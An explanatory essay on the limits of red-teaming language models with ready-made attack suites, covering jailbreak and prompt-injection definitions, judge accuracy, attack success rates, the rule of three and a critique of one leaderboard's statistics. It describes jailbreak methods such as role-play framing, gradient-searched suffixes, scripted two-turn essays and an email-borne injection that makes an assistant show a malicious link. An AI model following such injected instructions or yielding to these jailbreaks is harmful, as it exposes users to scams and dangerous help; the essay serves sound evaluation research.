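# What Red-Teaming Without Access to the Target Can and Cannot Certify About a Deployed Model

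## Attack suites built without the target model

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, when a "red team" stood in for the Soviet Union, and the term later spread to computer security (Feffer, Sinha et al., *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, red-teaming usually means trying to make the model produce something its developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for a weapon or a convincing scam. Some testers work on one model by hand for weeks. Others run a ready-made collection of attack prompts, called an *attack suite*, against the model and count how many succeed. Often the people who assembled the suite never used the model being tested, which is called the *target*.

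To *certify* here means to support a stated claim about a stated system at a stated level of confidence. A test of that kind yields a percentage, but a buyer or regulator wants to know about the *deployed system*, meaning the model together with the filters, instructions, tools and settings a company uses to serve it. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", but Feffer and colleagues object that this doesn't specify which flaws to look for, who should look for them or what access they should have. Access comes first, because the meaning of a success or a failure depends on what the attacker knew.

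### Refusals, jailbreaks and judges

A language model that has only learned to continue text will attempt almost any request. Developers therefore add *safety training*, which is further training on examples and on feedback from people or other models to make the model more likely to decline harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a refusal mechanism, because the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. Many developers also add defences outside the model, most commonly filters that check its input or output.

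A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. For example, suppose a publisher has trained a chatbot never to reveal how its detective novels end. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines. The reader then asks for a short play in which two librarians discuss the last chapter, and the chatbot writes dialogue that names the murderer. Real jailbreaks use this sort of role-play, as well as ciphers, translation into languages with little training data, and strings of apparent gibberish found by computer search. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) surveys the varieties.

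*Prompt injection* usually has a different victim, the user, because the hostile instructions sit in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft red-teamers, describes an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction, and when the assistant summarises the inbox, it shows the user a malicious link. Usage of the term varies. Purpura and colleagues apply "prompt injection" to any malicious instruction disguised as an innocent input, and call the email kind "indirect".

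The *judge* is the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. The crudest judges look for phrases, such as an apology at the start of the answer. Better ones are classifiers or language models that process the whole response. Researchers still use human judgments as the standard for checking automated judges. The HarmBench judge is a modified version of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. On a validation set, it agreed with human labels about 93% of the time, compared with 70% for a phrase-matching rule from earlier work.

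Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues count faulty code as a success if the model was clearly trying to write the harmful program, because they want to measure its safety training, not its skill. Some researchers count any response that is not an outright refusal, while others require the answer to actually serve the harmful purpose. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sometimes failed to reproduce published success rates, and they attributed part of the discrepancy to these differing standards.

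The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. HarmBench defines it for a single harmful behaviour $y$. An attack method $g$ produces prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ aimed at that behaviour, the target $f$ answers each one, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

An ASR depends on the target, the behaviour, the method and the judge. Changing any one of them can change the ASR, so nobody can read it as a fact about the target model without knowing the other three.

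### The request and the attack

HarmBench's design is worth examining mainly because it strictly separates the behaviour $y$ from the method $g$, two things that much reporting conflates.

HarmBench has a list of 510 harmful requests, which it calls behaviours, and a separate set of 18 attack methods from 12 papers, which turn requests into prompts. Of the requests, 200 are plain one-line requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of background material and 110 come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues wrote them by hand, working from a summary of the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and included no tricks to get the target to comply. In a run, the method generates prompts, the target answers them, and the judge scores the answers. Because the request list does not depend on the method, any method can be tested with any suitable request on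 any model it has the access to attack. HarmBench reports such comparisons across 33 models.

Two of the 18 methods are very simple. "Direct Request" sends the bare request, and "Human Jailbreaks" pastes the same request into a fixed set of templates that people had shared online. On Vicuna 7B, a small open model, the bare requests succeeded 24.3% of the time and the templates raised that to 39.0%. On version 1106 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the bare requests succeeded 33.0% of the time and the templates only 2.8%, perhaps because the model had learned to react to the templates. So a low success rate for an attack does not imply a low success rate for the bare request inside it.

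Maple and colleagues, working for the industry consortium MLCommons, make the same distinction in different terms. They call the kind of harm a *hazard* and the mechanism an *attack*. A *seed prompt* is the bare request, and an *attack prompt* is the same request after transformation. They send both prompts to every model and report the difference in the share of safe answers, which they call the Resilience Gap.

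The distinction between harmful requests and the attacks used to deliver them also matters in news coverage. Early in 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and every jailbreak attempt succeeded. Fortune (2025) reported that the model had failed against 50 common "jailbreak" prompts. SecurityWeek described the test more precisely, reporting that the 50 prompts came from HarmBench and that Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on them. The prompts were therefore the requests, and the algorithm supplied the attack. A model that answers 50 harmful requests without any attack has almost no safety training, but one that fails against an algorithm may have plenty. The next question is whether the algorithm used the model's responses to refine its attacks.

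### What "target-agnostic" means

An attack suite is *target-agnostic* with respect to a model when its attacks are created and chosen without any information about that model. Such information includes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its answers, its design, and its particular defences.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreaking method as a process that takes a system $L_0$, some practice requests $D_0$ and a judge $J_0$, and produces a set of prompt transformations. A tester then applies the transformations to a target $L$. The attack is "direct" if $L_0=L$ and a "transfer" attack if $L_0\neq L$, in which case other researchers call $L_0$ a *surrogate* model. An attack is target-agnostic only if, beyond $L_0\neq L$, nobody uses $L$ afterwards to decide which transformations to keep and the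 attack writer has not studied a description of $L$'s filters. It does not need a surrogate, so a template that someone wrote from imagination qualifies.

Whether an attack suite is target-agnostic depends on the target as well as the suite. One of HarmBench's strongest methods, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses a model's weights to search for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added to the end of a request. For the transfer version, HarmBench ran this search on four open models at once, two from the Llama 2 family and two from the Vicuna family, and then tested the resulting prompts on every model. Those prompts are target-agnostic when used against GPT-4 but not against Vicuna 7B, because Vicuna 7B was one of the four models used in the search. The reverse is true of another method, TAP-Transfer, whose prompts were developed against GPT-4. HarmBench's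 results therefore mix both kinds of test within a single column, without marking which is which.

The definition covers attacks but not requests. It has to leave requests out because a test that ignored what developers forbid would be pointless, and HarmBench takes its requests from developers' usage policies. But the target can still influence a test if its answers are used to choose the requests. Maple and colleagues began with about 12,000 prompts and ran them on 12 systems. They kept the prompts that at least two systems had answered unsafely, ranked these by how many systems had answered safely, and took the top 75 in each hazard category, from which two reviewers picked 24. If one of those 12 systems were later tested, its own answers would have helped set the baseline for measuring it.

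Target-agnostic testing is narrower than *black-box* testing, though people often confuse the two. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, black-box attackers can't see the model's internals, but they can send queries, read the refusals, revise their prompts and practise on surrogates. White-box attackers also have the weights. A black-box attacker who reads many refusals can learn a lot about a model. Maple and colleagues also call their threat model black-box, though their attacker sends one prompt and never revises it. The term means that a tester couldn't see the model's internals, but it doesn't specify how much the tester learned about the model.

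*Fixed* testing is also easily confused with target-agnostic testing. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines static attacks, in the prompt-injection setting, as fixed templates that do not observe the deployed defence. In ordinary usage, though, "fixed" only means that the prompts stay the same during the test. A tester could optimise prompts on the target, save them, and replay them later as a fixed suite. Many fixed attacks are, like these, not target-agnostic. Target-agnostic attacks are always fixed, though, because they use nothing from the target and so cannot react to it.

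| Kind of test | What the attack's maker has learned from the target | Do the prompts change during the test? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-agnostic suite | Nothing | No | GCG transfer prompts run on GPT-4 |
| Fixed suite tuned on the target | Earlier answers, or weights | No | The same prompts run on Vicuna 7B |
| Black-box adaptive attack | Answers to the attacker's queries | Yes | PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites its prompt after each failure |
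| White-box adaptive attack | Weights, and usually answers too | Yes | GCG run directly on the target |

Building a suite without the target model also doesn't prevent the target from being trained on the suite. A developer may have trained its model on every prompt in a public suite, even if the suite's makers had never heard of that model.

### Hard cases

Testers often keep using a suite after the model version it was tuned on has been replaced. Tuning prompts on version 1 requires neither the weights nor the answers of version 2, but the prompts still draw on version 2's design insofar as the two versions share training data, methods or starting weights, and they can share a great deal. *Security Stress Test*, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but that an unmodified public jailbreak developed for its predecessor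 still worked. It seems right to say that a suite tuned on a close ancestor is not target-agnostic, and to ask testers to state how the models are related. HarmBench's human-written templates raise a milder form of this problem, because people discovered jailbreaks of that kind by trying them on closed commercial models after release, and later versions of those models are then used as targets.

The rules of Maple and colleagues' benchmark bar any model that helped build the attacks from being a target, because the attacks would be partly optimised against it. After running the benchmark, they noticed that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, had written the prompts for one attack, and that a compressed copy of the same model was among the eight targets under a slightly different name. They kept both and worked out how much the overlap could distort the results.

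Let $R$ be the fraction of that model's answers under attack that the judge marked as violations. Eleven attacks contributed about equally. At worst, every prompt from the tainted attack succeeded, in which case the other ten averaged $(11R-1)/10$. Leaving the tainted attack out would then lower the rate by

$$R-\frac{11R-1}{10}=\frac{1-R}{10}.$$

At $R=0.3$ that is seven percentage points, which is not small, although Maple and colleagues say it would leave the model's grade unchanged. The bound also covers only that one attack. The team had chosen the most successful settings for each attack by testing them on three models, including the same Qwen model, so its answers also influenced the settings for the other attacks. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that its Resilience Gap may be too high for this reason. In the next version they intend to match models by their underlying weights rather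 than by the names providers give them.

The word "choosing" in the definition matters when a tester starts from a large pool of prompts. Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts, all written without access to the target, runs them on the target, and publishes only the 40 that succeed. The target was then used to choose the suite, even though it wasn't used to write the prompts. The 4% success rate over the whole pool is a target-agnostic result, but the 40 have a 100% success rate on that target by construction. The same 40 would be target-agnostic again if run on a different model. A tester can also filter the pool on separate development models from the start, as Jailbreak Distillation does.

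A milder form of this selection is common, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how much it can raise a success rate. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. One study they examine took the best of 392 responses to each request and compared the result with a rival method that had a single try. With $p=0.01$ and $K=392$, the chance of at least one success is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each and with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83% of the requests, the judge marked at least one answer as a success. Counting the best of 50 is legitimate, and the suite stays target-agnostic if the tester fixes the rule beforehand and reports it. But the resulting number measures how often at least one of 50 attempts succeeds, which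 is not what most readers will take it to mean.

Some suites contain conversations. Purpura and colleagues relay an example in which the attacker wants a model to claim that people have overstated the health effects of the herbicide Agent Orange. The attacker first asks for an essay on the terrible harm the herbicide did, and then for an essay taking the opposite view. The second message can be written before the test begins, because it makes sense whatever the model wrote in the first essay. A script like that is target-agnostic, although by the second turn the model is also reading its own earlier answer. A script with branches, where the tester sends one follow-up after a refusal and another after a partial answer, is a weak adaptive attack even if every message in it is years old, because the target's behaviour selects the prompt.

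The same method can produce attacks that are target-agnostic or target-specific, depending on its setup. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) has an attacking model write between 1,000 and 10,000 candidate prompts at once. The basic variant tries them on a small surrogate, Llama-3 8B, takes five answers to each, and keeps only the prompts for which a judge marks all five as harmful. These prompts are target-agnostic when used against GPT-4o, but not when the target is Llama-3 8B itself, as it is in one of the paper's comparisons. In the fine-tuned variant, the attacking model trains on what did and did not work against a particular victim, so its prompts reflect that victim's weaknesses.

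The most awkward case is an attack-finding program that transfers between models. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to write whole red-teaming programs instead of searching for prompts directly. It scores each program by its ASR on a small open model such as Llama-2-7B or Qwen3-8B, keeps the best one, asks GPT-5 to improve on it, and repeats the cycle. A finished program was then run, without retuning, on models it had not been tested on before. On HarmBench requests, it reached an ASR of 100% on GPT-5.1 and 60% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

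The attack programs in *AGENTICRED* can use the target's responses, although the paper's notation suggests otherwise by writing the attack prompt as $p=A(I)$, a function of the harmful request $I$ alone. The programs can call two helper functions, one that queries the target and one that gets a verdict from the judge. The best program sends a first round of attacks, picks the most successful, combines and mutates them, and collects the phrases the target used to refuse so that it can avoid them. It repeats this whole process for each new model.

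Although the program's design is target-agnostic, its prompts depend on the target. AgenticRed therefore belongs with adaptive attacks, because the prompts are what the target receives and so are what matter for evaluation. Its 100% on GPT-5.1 shows that a search procedure carried over, but does not measure how well a fixed list of prompts would have done. Yuan and colleagues call their systems "query-agnostic", an easily misread term that means one program serves for many harmful requests.

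### Why testers use ready-made suites

Some people would not call running a ready-made suite red-teaming. One of the eight lessons Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from their work at Microsoft is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". A benchmark measures kinds of harm that are already defined, while a red team looks for new ones in a complete product. By that standard, a target-agnostic suite is a benchmark made of adversarial prompts. Such prompts are also reportedly becoming less effective. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) notes that single-prompt jailbreaks increasingly fail as models improve, while attackers who adapt remain a threat. Testers still use the suites, mostly for practical reasons.

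The obvious reason to build an attack suite without the target model is to save money. Mazeika and colleagues report that the attack method GCG needs 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre processor, to produce one prompt for a model of 7 billion parameters. Producing one prompt for each of HarmBench's 400 text requests would take more than 130 hours, and a tester who tunes on the target has to repeat that search for every new model. A tester with a transferable suite searches only once. The prompt-injection study *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* ran fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on a subset of only 40, because running every adaptive attack on all the cases would have cost too much. Human testers cost even more, which limits how many cases they can cover and how varied those cases are.

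Other people can also rerun a saved prompt. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) says this is why JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, archives its attack prompts, and adds that the whole test can run cheaply on cloud services. HarmBench's attack strings were released in February 2024. A program like AgenticRed is harder to repeat because it mutates its prompts at random, so a second run will produce different ones. Repeatability is less common in the field than one might expect. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, mostly by AI companies, and found that only half had led to the publication of specific examples of harmful output and that no reporting standard required it.

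The choice of attack prompts also affects fairness between models. If one developer's model faces prompts tuned against it and a competitor's does not, the comparison is unfair, even if nobody intended it to be. This is why MLCommons excludes models that helped to build its attacks, and why the Qwen overlap warranted disclosure. Giving every model the same prompts is usually the first step toward a fair comparison, but the judge and the test settings have to match as well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of answer the tester allows could change the ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges used in earlier work.

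Finally, many testers have to use attacks built without the target model because they can't get its weights. HarmBench's results table has blanks for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini wherever a method needs the model's weights, and only the transfer version of GCG could be run on them. Outside testers can still send prompts, as the US standards agency NIST did when it compared models using one common jailbreaking technique. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US reference models.

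Even sending prompts can be a problem. Maple and colleagues left closed commercial models out of their first full release partly because the terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. The other reason was that running the attacks on a company's own servers reveals them to that company, and MLCommons keeps its attacks secret so that developers cannot train against them.

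## What successful and unsuccessful attacks prove

Suppose a tester has run a ready-made suite against a deployed model and counted the successes. The count could serve as evidence for any of these claims, which run from weakest to strongest:

1. This attack works.
2. The ASR on this suite is $x$.
3. The success rate of attacks drawn the same way is below $x$.
4. Real attackers will need at least this much effort.
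5. No attack works.

Testing with a fixed suite can show that an attack works, but no amount of testing can show that every attack fails. If the judge is reliable, the results also give the attack success rate for that suite. They can set an upper limit on the success rate of similar attacks only if the tester drew the suite at random from a defined pool of attacks, which few testers do. A claim about real attackers also needs evidence about those attackers, which a suite doesn't contain.

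### What one success proves

The claim that no attack works covers every possible input, so one counterexample refutes it, however many other attacks have failed. A target-agnostic attack is an especially damaging counterexample, because its author knew nothing about the model and a real attacker can copy it. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, an old public jailbreak was enough to show that DeepSeek had left a known weakness open. *Security Stress Test* reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested, including chemical weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

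Some successful attacks matter more than others, though. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, to rate jailbreaks much as security teams already rate software flaws. The rating would depend on how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies and how easy it is to use. An ASR includes none of these factors, so a jailbreak that extracts a rude limerick counts as much as one that extracts a working cyberattack.

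The reported success also has to be real. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the report on a large FAR.AI test of frontier models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their automated judge by hand. In a random sample of 100 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the judge flagged two as successful jailbreaks, and the human reviewers rejected both. At that 2% error rate, a judge would flag 1,200 successes in 60,000 answers from a model that nobody had broken. If a tester's case rests on a handful of successes, somebody should read those answers to confirm them.

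### What the score describes

A reader can take the attack success rate on a test suite at face value as a record of how one model did on those prompts, with that judge, on that date. The same is true of a score on the safety index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced on 1 December, which combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether models' refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

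A suite's attack success rate (ASR) describes only the attacks in that suite. Attacks in general have no success rate until someone specifies where they come from. Suppose a suite has 50 strong attacks that succeed 40% of the time and 50 weak ones that never succeed. Its ASR is 20%. If the tester adds another 100 weak attacks, the ASR falls to 10% even though the model hasn't changed.

### No successes in $n$ tries

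Surgeons had to interpret records with no failures long before AI testers did. A surgeon who reports 100 operations without a death has not shown that the operation is never fatal. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) reminded surgeons of a rule that the statistician Hanley had set out in 1983, now known as the rule of three.

Let each attack succeed with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that all $n$ attacks fail is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

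$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ failed attacks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about $3/n$, which is 0.3% for 1,000 attacks. If the true rate were higher, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The approximation is good even for small samples. At $n=20$ it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

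Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the series. The true rate may have been the same in all of them, but the small series provided very little information about it.

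A low rate per try doesn't protect a model from people who try many times. An attack with a 0.1% chance of success, tried 5,000 times, succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-0.999^{5000}\approx 99.3\%.$$

A tester needs about 3,000 clean tries, meaning tries with no break, to show that the break rate is below 0.1% per try. If an attacker gets $m$ tries, the rate per try has to be below about $0.05/m$ to keep the chance of a break below 5%. By the rule of three, the tester needs nearly $60m$ clean tries to show that, or about sixty times as many tries as the attacker gets.

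Rates of this size are realistic. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a public red-teaming contest held in November 2026. Attacks succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant of the 24 models, and on 11.4% against the least resistant. At 0.3%, an attacker whose attempts were independent would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 231 attempts, and a 95% chance in 1,000.

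But real attempts are not independent, and they don't all have the same chance of success. Across 26 models, the same tracker recorded 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. If every attempt had independently had a 2.8% chance of success, a participant who made 100 attempts would have had only about a 6% chance of failing every time. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever broke a model. Many of the others probably gave up early, but skill and the choice of target surely mattered too, so an average over everyone's attempts is a poor guide to what any particular attacker will achieve.

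A success rate of 0.1% can also arise in two ways. If a prompt works once in 1,000 tries because the model's answers are partly random, resending it will eventually work. If one prompt in 1,000 always works and the rest never do, the attacker has to keep changing the prompt. Sending each prompt only once does not show which case applies.

### Near-duplicate attacks

The rule of three assumes independent tries, but the prompts in a test suite routinely aren't independent. Someone who pastes 20 harmful requests into each of 50 templates has 1,000 prompts but only 50 attack methods. If a model has learned to spot a template, it will probably refuse all 20 prompts that use it, and the tester will learn little more from the last 19 refusals than from the first.

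Survey statisticians handle this with an *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent tries that would carry the same information. With $n$ prompts in groups of $m$,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the whole group always succeeds or fails together. With $m=20$ and $\rho=0.5$, the 1,000 prompts are worth about 95 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean record rises from 0.3% to about 3%.

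If every attack fails, the tester can't estimate $\rho$ from the results, because they don't vary and $\rho$ measures how they vary together. The tester has to guess $\rho$ or use an estimate from a weaker model on which some attacks worked.

Near-duplicates are not a problem if the tester draws at random from a pool that contains them. The draws are then independent, so the rule of three holds for the pool with the full $n$. The effective sample size is smaller when the tester generalizes to a wider population, such as jailbreak ideas in general. FAR.AI's leaderboard is a useful example because its makers drew at random and published their sampling method.

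### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, for example by asking the model to fill the gaps in a chapter of an invented technical book. Another 21 are additions such as a persona or an appeal to authority, 17 transform the text by encoding it or turning it into an image, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. The techniques combine into more than 100 million valid attacks. The team drew 1,000 of these at random and had one experienced red-teamer build another 500 by hand.

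All the attacks were fixed, and Timm and colleagues did not optimise them for any particular model. But the red-teamer must have learned somewhere what works, possibly from earlier versions of the same models. The expert-made set is therefore slightly less target-agnostic than the random one.

The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are narrow technical questions that subject experts reviewed, and the rest are plainer requests with obvious harmful intent. An attack counts as a *universal jailbreak* for a model if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain, so "universal" refers only to breadth across requests within a domain.

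Testing every attack on all 72 requests per domain across four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the team used three rounds. The first round tested every attack on 8 requests per domain, for a total of 240,000 attempts, and an attack needed at least 4 successes to advance. The second round used 24 new requests per domain with the same 50% pass mark. Attacks that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests per domain, with a pass mark of 75%.

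| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-made attacks | 95% bounds on the rate among random attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 5.0% to 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1.1% to 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | at most 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | at most 0.3% |

The bounds for Grok and Gemini in the last column come from the Wilson formula, a standard interval for proportions that Timm and colleagues also use. The bounds for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the rule of three. Gemini's lower bound is more than three times the upper bound for those two models, so the gap is not luck. The upper bound also covers attacks that nobody ran. Fewer than 0.3% of attacks drawn the same way as the fixed suite are universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge scores them.

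But 0.3% of $10^8$ is 300,000, so a model could have about that many working universal jailbreaks in this pool alone and still have a reasonable chance of passing the test. The figure is approximate because the team spread its random draws evenly over the 23 core strategies, which may not have equal numbers of combinations. The even spread also gave each strategy only 43 or 44 draws, and 43 failures on their own are compatible with a success rate of almost 7%. One strategy might work fairly often against Claude Fable 5, and the test could easily have missed it.

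The evidence is even weaker for strategies that aren't on the list. The 23 core strategies aren't a random sample of all the strategies attackers will ever think of, but even if they were, the failure of all 23 would only put a 95% upper bound of 12% on the share of strategies that work. The effective $n$ for this broader claim is at most 23, and the 1,000 combinations built from the core strategies don't raise it.

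The rule of three does not strictly apply to the expert-made attacks, since one person chose them and they were not drawn from a defined pool, but they are still some evidence. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, against 6.3% of the random ones, a twelvefold advantage. If the expert had the same advantage on Claude Fable 5, 500 failures would lower the plausible rate among random attacks to about 0.05%, or 50,000 combinations. That assumption seems sensible, and Timm and colleagues offer some support for it. Across the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with a domain, the expert did best where random search also did best (a rank correlation of 0.93). However, those are the two weak models, and nobody knows whether the techniques that work on Grok are the ones to try on a well-defended model.

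The results also depend on settings. Timm and colleagues tested models through the developers' APIs, mostly at high reasoning levels, which they say generally make a model harder to jailbreak. They ran the first round on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level, so those two passed under conditions slightly less favourable to the model. A company that serves one of these models at a low reasoning level, or with tools attached, is deploying a different system, and the bound doesn't apply to it.

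### What the $14,200 figure means

In FAR.AI's headline results, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about \$58 for Grok 4.5 and \$278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against more than \$14,200 for the other two models. These figures look like estimates of how much effort a real attacker will need, which is what a buyer would most like to know.

The estimate behind the \$14,200 assumes an attacker who takes attacks from the pool in random order. The attacker tries each one on 8 requests, drops it if it does badly, and otherwise runs it on about 100 requests to confirm that it is reliable. The attacker stops at the first confirmed universal jailbreak. The expected cost is roughly

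$$\text{price per attempt}\times\text{attempts per candidate}\times\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\times\text{redundancy},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of candidate attacks tested and $w_v$ is the probability that candidate $v$ passes both stages. The sum of the $w_v$ is thus the number of candidates expected to pass, and the fraction is the average number that the attacker has to work through.

The last factor discounts successes from near-duplicate attacks. Timm and colleagues base the discount on how many techniques two attacks share, so ten successful variations on one idea count for little more than one success, while ten unrelated successes count as ten. The discount affects only attacks that have some chance of passing, so it has no effect when every attack fails.

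With no successes, the sum of the $w_v$ goes to zero and the cost goes to infinity. Timm and colleagues therefore replace the sum with 3, the number from the rule of three. With 1,000 candidates, this gives an average search of about 333 candidates. They write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker will have to spend at least \$14,200 to find it.

That wording is too strong, because \$14,200 is an average cost at a success rate of 0.3%, and attackers can be lucky. At that rate, the chance of success within 100 candidates is

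$$1-0.997^{100}\approx 26\%.$$

Half of all attackers would succeed within 231 candidates, and one in twenty within 17. If each candidate costs the same, 17 would cost about \$700. The average cost for attackers of this kind is probably above \$14,200, but some would pay far less.

The \$14,200 figure also seems to be a single ceiling rather than a cost worked out for each model. It is identical for every model and domain in which nothing worked, though the models' prices differ. Testing a candidate on 8 requests before committing to 100 should make failures much cheaper, and it cuts the estimate for Grok 4.5 in the chemical domain from \$719 to \$102, but the \$14,200 doesn't change.

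The estimated cost of a successful attack depends heavily on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at \$24. The more elaborate estimate in the technical report is \$206 for the same domain, or \$954 for an attacker who skips the first stage. Timm and colleagues found that the ranking of the models held under every change of method they tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices. They say that the prices assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and are a relative measure for anyone else.

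More seriously, real attackers aren't limited to this pool. They can write new attacks and revise them after a refusal. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concluded a month before FAR.AI's test that even the best models are still "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". The two results are compatible because Franco's attacks were sustained, while FAR.AI's did not adapt.

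Timing skilled attackers gives a different sort of evidence about effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that the institute broke every system it tried, but that the time needed for a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. A fixed suite could not have measured that improvement. But a break after 7 hours shows only that 7 hours were enough for that team. Only failed attempts can support a claim that attackers need *at least* a given amount of effort, and only for attackers no better than those who failed.

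### Successes that the judge missed

The value of a clean record also depends on whether the judge notices successful attacks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing treatments, raises the same concern about medical trials that report no harmful events. It recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting such events were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

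FAR.AI's judge runs three automated checks using a small OpenAI model. The first rates how far an answer complies, the second checks whether it addresses the request, and the third measures how much of a list of harmful details it contains. An answer counts as a successful attack only if it passes all three. Red-teamers at FAR.AI labelled 600 answers by hand for comparison. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the real successes.

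That is a sensible bias if the aim is to avoid accusing a model unfairly. It weakens the evidence from a clean record, however. If misses fall evenly across answers, the judge's score is 76.4% of the true success rate, so to score 75% an attack must really work on

$$\frac{0.75}{1-0.236}\approx 98\%$$

of the requests. An attack that worked on 90% would be ample for a criminal, yet on average it would score about 69% and fall short. "No universal jailbreak found" therefore means something closer to "no nearly perfect jailbreak found".

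In biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes, so even a perfect attack would score 67% on average, below the pass mark. No attack was universal in biology on any of the four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the judge's misses are probably not the main reason. The same procedure found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, so the misses can't be spread evenly across attacks, and some attacks must produce answers that the judge recognises well. The developers also seem to guard biology more closely. Filters at Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blocked more than 80% of the biological requests sent without a jailbreak before the model wrote anything.

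The miss rate is unknown for the strongest models. The hand-labelled sample included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but review found no real successes among them, so there were none the judge could have missed. Timm and colleagues argue that misses don't affect the comparison between models, because miss rates are similar across models. But they could compare rates only for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), both of which are easy to break. A well-defended model might fail differently, for instance by giving a partial or hedged answer, which a strict judge is more likely to reject.

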